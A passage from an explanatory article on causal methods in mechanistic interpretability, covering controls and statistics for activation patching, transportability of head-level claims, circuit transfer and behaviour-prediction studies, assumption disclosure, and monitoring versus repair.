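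| Untrained model | Repeats the observational analysis on copies with random weights | A pattern that comes from the architecture or the words in the prompts |
| Held-out prompts | Chooses the heads on some questions and measures their effect on others | An effect inflated by selection |
| Unrelated task | Patches or ablates the same heads where "carefully" plays no part | Heads that the model needs for almost any answer |
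| Resampling | Redraws the questions and repeats the analysis | A difference that depends on a few questions |

A single random set isn't enough, as the Geneformer results suggest. Suppose restoring the top 10 heads recovers 40% of the effect on held-out questions. The researcher patches 99 matched random sets, and 6 of them recover at least 40%. The p-value is (1 + 6)/(1 + 99), or 0.07, so the chosen heads don't clearly outperform random ones. Some random sets will contain heads that matter, which makes the test harder to pass.

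To get a 95% interval for the 40%, she draws 500 questions with replacement from her 500 held-out ones, recomputes the recovery, and repeats this 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. She doesn't need to run the model again, because she can reuse the stored effect for each question. If several prompts share a question, or several questions share a pair of identities, she has to draw each group as a unit. For an interval on a head's *rank*, she has to redraw the questions used for selection and rank the heads again each time. A head that comes first in the full sample might then have an interval from 1st to 30th.

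## Testing whether an attribution holds on new inputs

Testing on held-out questions can confirm that a head's effect isn't an accident of the questions used to select it. But held-out questions usually come from the same dataset and use the same template, so a finding that passes this test can still fail on prompts in another format.

Joshi and colleagues write the result of patching a set of components $S$ as

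$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\pi(y \mid do(h_S \leftarrow \tilde h_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The researcher has chosen the distribution of prompts $p$, the replacement activations $\tilde h_S$ and the output $y$. With other choices, the inequality becomes a different claim, which she hasn't tested.

Their example is attention head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9) in a model that completes "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" with "John". The researcher replaces the head's activation with its activation on a prompt with the names swapped. If the answer shifts towards "Mary", she can say that intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour on the task under the conditions she tested. As in their refusal example, she can't conclude from this that the head is *the* mechanism or that the effect will hold on all similar prompts.

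To extend the claim to new prompts, she has to argue that they resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied this problem under the name transportability, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt their approach. In the simplest case, the effect $\Delta$ depends on a known property $z$ of the prompt and is otherwise the same in the old and new prompts. The average effect on the new prompts is then

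$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

Suppose restoring a head raises the logit difference by 2 on questions with short options and has no effect on questions with long ones. If 80% of the tested questions have short options, the average effect is 1.6. The researcher can then predict, without any more patching, that the average effect should be 0.4 on a new set where 20% of the questions have short options. She can't make such a prediction for a kind of prompt she never tested, and her prediction may be wrong if the effect also depends on something she didn't record.

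Joshi and colleagues consider it still an open research question whether such criteria can predict in practice how far an edit will generalise. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

### Running a circuit on other inputs

Some findings do transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce most of its performance on a task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten others and then the first five again, and the correct output was the sixth word. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

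Circuits from different bands contained different connections, but they worked about as well on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. It also detected a real difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

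A test of whether a circuit holds on new inputs has to switch off everything outside the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. With those extra connections active, a poor circuit could easily seem to transfer.

These results also make it harder to interpret circuits that don't overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports two groups of prompt templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuits of one group share almost nothing with those of the other. The model might use two mechanisms, and running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test this directly.

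Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the template, a mild change for a study of prompt sensitivity. They cite earlier work in which the IOI circuit failed on some harmless variations of the input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore groups prompts by how the model seems to process them before looking for a circuit in each group. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that before testing whether a circuit transfers to another model, researchers also have to decide what would make two circuits the same.

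### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Researchers who want to know what a model will do on new inputs should perhaps test that directly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that observational methods can predict this behaviour even where ablation supports the opposite conclusion.

One study trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One checks only that there are equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the other also checks that they nest properly. A string such as ")(" shows which rule a model has learned, because its counts match but it isn't properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings like ")(", scored by the nesting rule, some models got everything wrong and a few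 got everything right.

The researchers used only ordinary strings to look for "hierarchical" heads. At the end of the string, the attention of such a head separates positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head.

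The table shows how well different predictors ranked unseen models by whether they followed the nesting rule, measured by AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Random unseen models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

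Looking inside the models was therefore less useful than knowing how they were trained, except when the training settings were unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. It often had a large effect on the new strings, and the effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Ablation lowered accuracy in models whose heads attended to violations of the nesting rule, but raised it in models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations only if the string also ends in one. Sign-matching heads therefore seemed to work against nesting, although both kinds of head were more common in models that nest.

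Ablating the heads on ordinary strings would have misled a researcher into concluding that they hardly matter. However, the reversal is less clear than it looks, because it depends on how the heads are sorted. It appears when they are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which the predictions used, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both kinds of head. A quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to attending to violations on the new strings.

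A second experiment separates prediction from causation more clearly. It tested 79 models, each with 19 million parameters, on turning statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammar produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". The presence of a head that attended to the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which rule a model followed, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating these heads in the 59 models that had them changed the probability of the right auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average.

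Other components may have compensated for the ablation. Alternatively, the same factor in training may have led a model both to learn the grammatical rule and to develop the head. Such a confounder would be a problem for a causal claim, but not for a forecast, as long as the new models come from the same kind of training.

This is hard to apply to a large language model. The parenthesis models had at most 153,000 parameters, and the predictions came from comparing many similarly trained models, which a researcher studying one large model doesn't have. Li and colleagues also expect single heads and random variation to matter less in larger models. Outside synthetic tasks, nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned. The experiments show that a non-causal pattern can predict generalisation, but not that such patterns usually do.

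### Causal features as predictors in a larger model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal features to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. They tested ordinary prompts and ten sets of changed ones, with changes such as typos, rephrased templates and another language. Features with a known causal role predicted correctness better than features without one. On one task, which asked whether a price fell within a range, typos alone lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 80%.

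They trained the same kind of probe on activations from different places. Some of these activations carried a variable that earlier interventions had shown the model to use, such as the position of a name in IOI sentences. Averaging the reported AUROC scores gives:

| Predictor of a correct answer | Ordinary prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe on activations outside the causal variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |
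| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On ordinary prompts, the last-token probe was almost as good as the causal one. The difference grew when the prompts changed, as we would expect if the last-token probe had partly learned patterns specific to the original prompts.

However, on rephrased IOI sentences the causal probe scored 0.67, lower than the 0.75 for the probe on activations outside the causal variables. Huang and colleagues got better results with another method, which did best on eight of the ten changed sets. It inserts the causal activations from a new prompt into runs on familiar prompts and checks whether the answers change as they should. But some early-layer activations with strong causal effects were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

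### Stating the assumptions

Two reviews suggest that researchers often leave the conditions of their causal claims unstated, though neither gives a reliable figure. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, with human oversight, compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In just over half, the wording could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supports. When seven models repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The result depends heavily on how words like "encodes" are classified, which is as a counterfactual claim under the coding rules but as a claim about association in the paper's checklist for authors.

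Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, searched ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the causal claim. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions. Eight at least partly treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and only one person coded them.

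A larger review of 30 papers found no such section either, but this is weak evidence because its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders also often disagreed, so the number of papers that substituted a validation score for an assumption is either 19 or 26, depending on how one resolves the disagreements.

Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
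2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the effect.
3. List the assumptions in the main text, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Some researchers name three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the output measure reflects the behaviour of interest. But a researcher can measure a patch's effect on her own prompts without any of these assumptions, by rerunning the model. She needs the assumption about dormant pathways if she claims that the patched component has the same role in ordinary runs, and the one about completeness only if she claims to have found the whole mechanism.

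Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and reply that engineers can avoid causal language. They also address the worry that disclosures would become boilerplate, answering that reviewers should check whether the assumptions and tests have substance. Their paper seems to have no published reply yet.

Their main example of an unstated assumption comes from Makelov and colleagues, who found that a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway and called this an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this, objecting that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under their definition. If so, an author who worries about dormant pathways should also explain why a patch that uses one would undermine the particular claim.

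### A disclosure for one head

Suppose a researcher claims that head 3 in layer 14 helps cause the errors that appear when "Answer now" becomes "Answer carefully". With invented results, her disclosure could begin like this:

| Item | What she reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal, and an average over prompts. The head carries part of the word's effect, and other heads may carry some too. |
| Inputs | 500 held-out questions with four options, in one English template, on one model |
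| Donor rule | The head's output from the "now" run on the same question, inserted into the "carefully" run from the changed word onward |
| Measure | Recovery of the logit difference, using the average logit of the three wrong options, and the share of flipped answers that become correct again |
| Result | 30% recovery (95% interval 24% to 36%), against at most 12% for 99 random heads from nearby layers, with similar changes in activation |

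She would withdraw the claim if the head recovered no more than the random heads did. Other results would only narrow it:

| Assumption | Result that would refute it | What would be left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The patch works through pathways that the model normally uses | The recovery disappears when she keeps later neurons within their normal range | The patch can restore the answer, but the head may not have caused the error |
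| The logit difference reflects the choice of answer | No more flipped answers become correct than with a random head | The head affects the scores but not the choice |
| The head's role is specific to "carefully" | The head recovers just as much of the effect of replacing "now" with "below" | The head carries the effect of changes in wording generally |
| The effect holds in other templates | In three new templates, the head recovers less than 10% | The claim applies only to the original template |

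The last row is the transfer test, and she should set the 10% threshold before running it. If "carefully" doesn't lower the logit difference in a new template, that template can't test the claim.

### Monitoring and repair

A researcher who only wants to monitor the model can skip most of this. She needs a signal that tends to accompany wrong answers on the prompts people send, whether or not it causes the errors. She still needs to keep testing it on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2026 paper on monitoring probes for Google's Gemini models because it reports how well the probes work and where they fail to generalise, without claiming to explain what the model computes.

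In the question-formation experiment, a developer choosing between finished models could sensibly pick one with the predictive head. To repair a model, however, she would have to know what changing it would do, and the ablations give no reason to think that adding this head to another model would fix its grammar. Training models until they showed the attention pattern would also be an intervention, and could break the correlation that made the pattern useful for choosing a model.

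Repair also requires a more precise description of the activations than monitoring does. Suppose a model represents sentiment $s$ and topic $t$, but the researcher's method recovers only the mixtures $u = s + t$ and $v = s - t$. A linear monitor can still compute sentiment exactly, as $(u+v)/2$. But if she edits the model by raising $u$ by 1 without changing $v$, sentiment and topic both rise by 0.5. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a classifier can work with linearly mixed features, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating them.

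Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one. They are responding to a pragmatic view, put forward by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and others, that methods should be judged by their success on well-chosen test tasks. A patch that restores the right answers after "carefully" in one template might do nothing in the next, or might change answers that were already right. The researcher can look for such failures by trying many new prompts. Even if the patch has worked so far, an explanation of what the head does would help her decide which prompts to try first.
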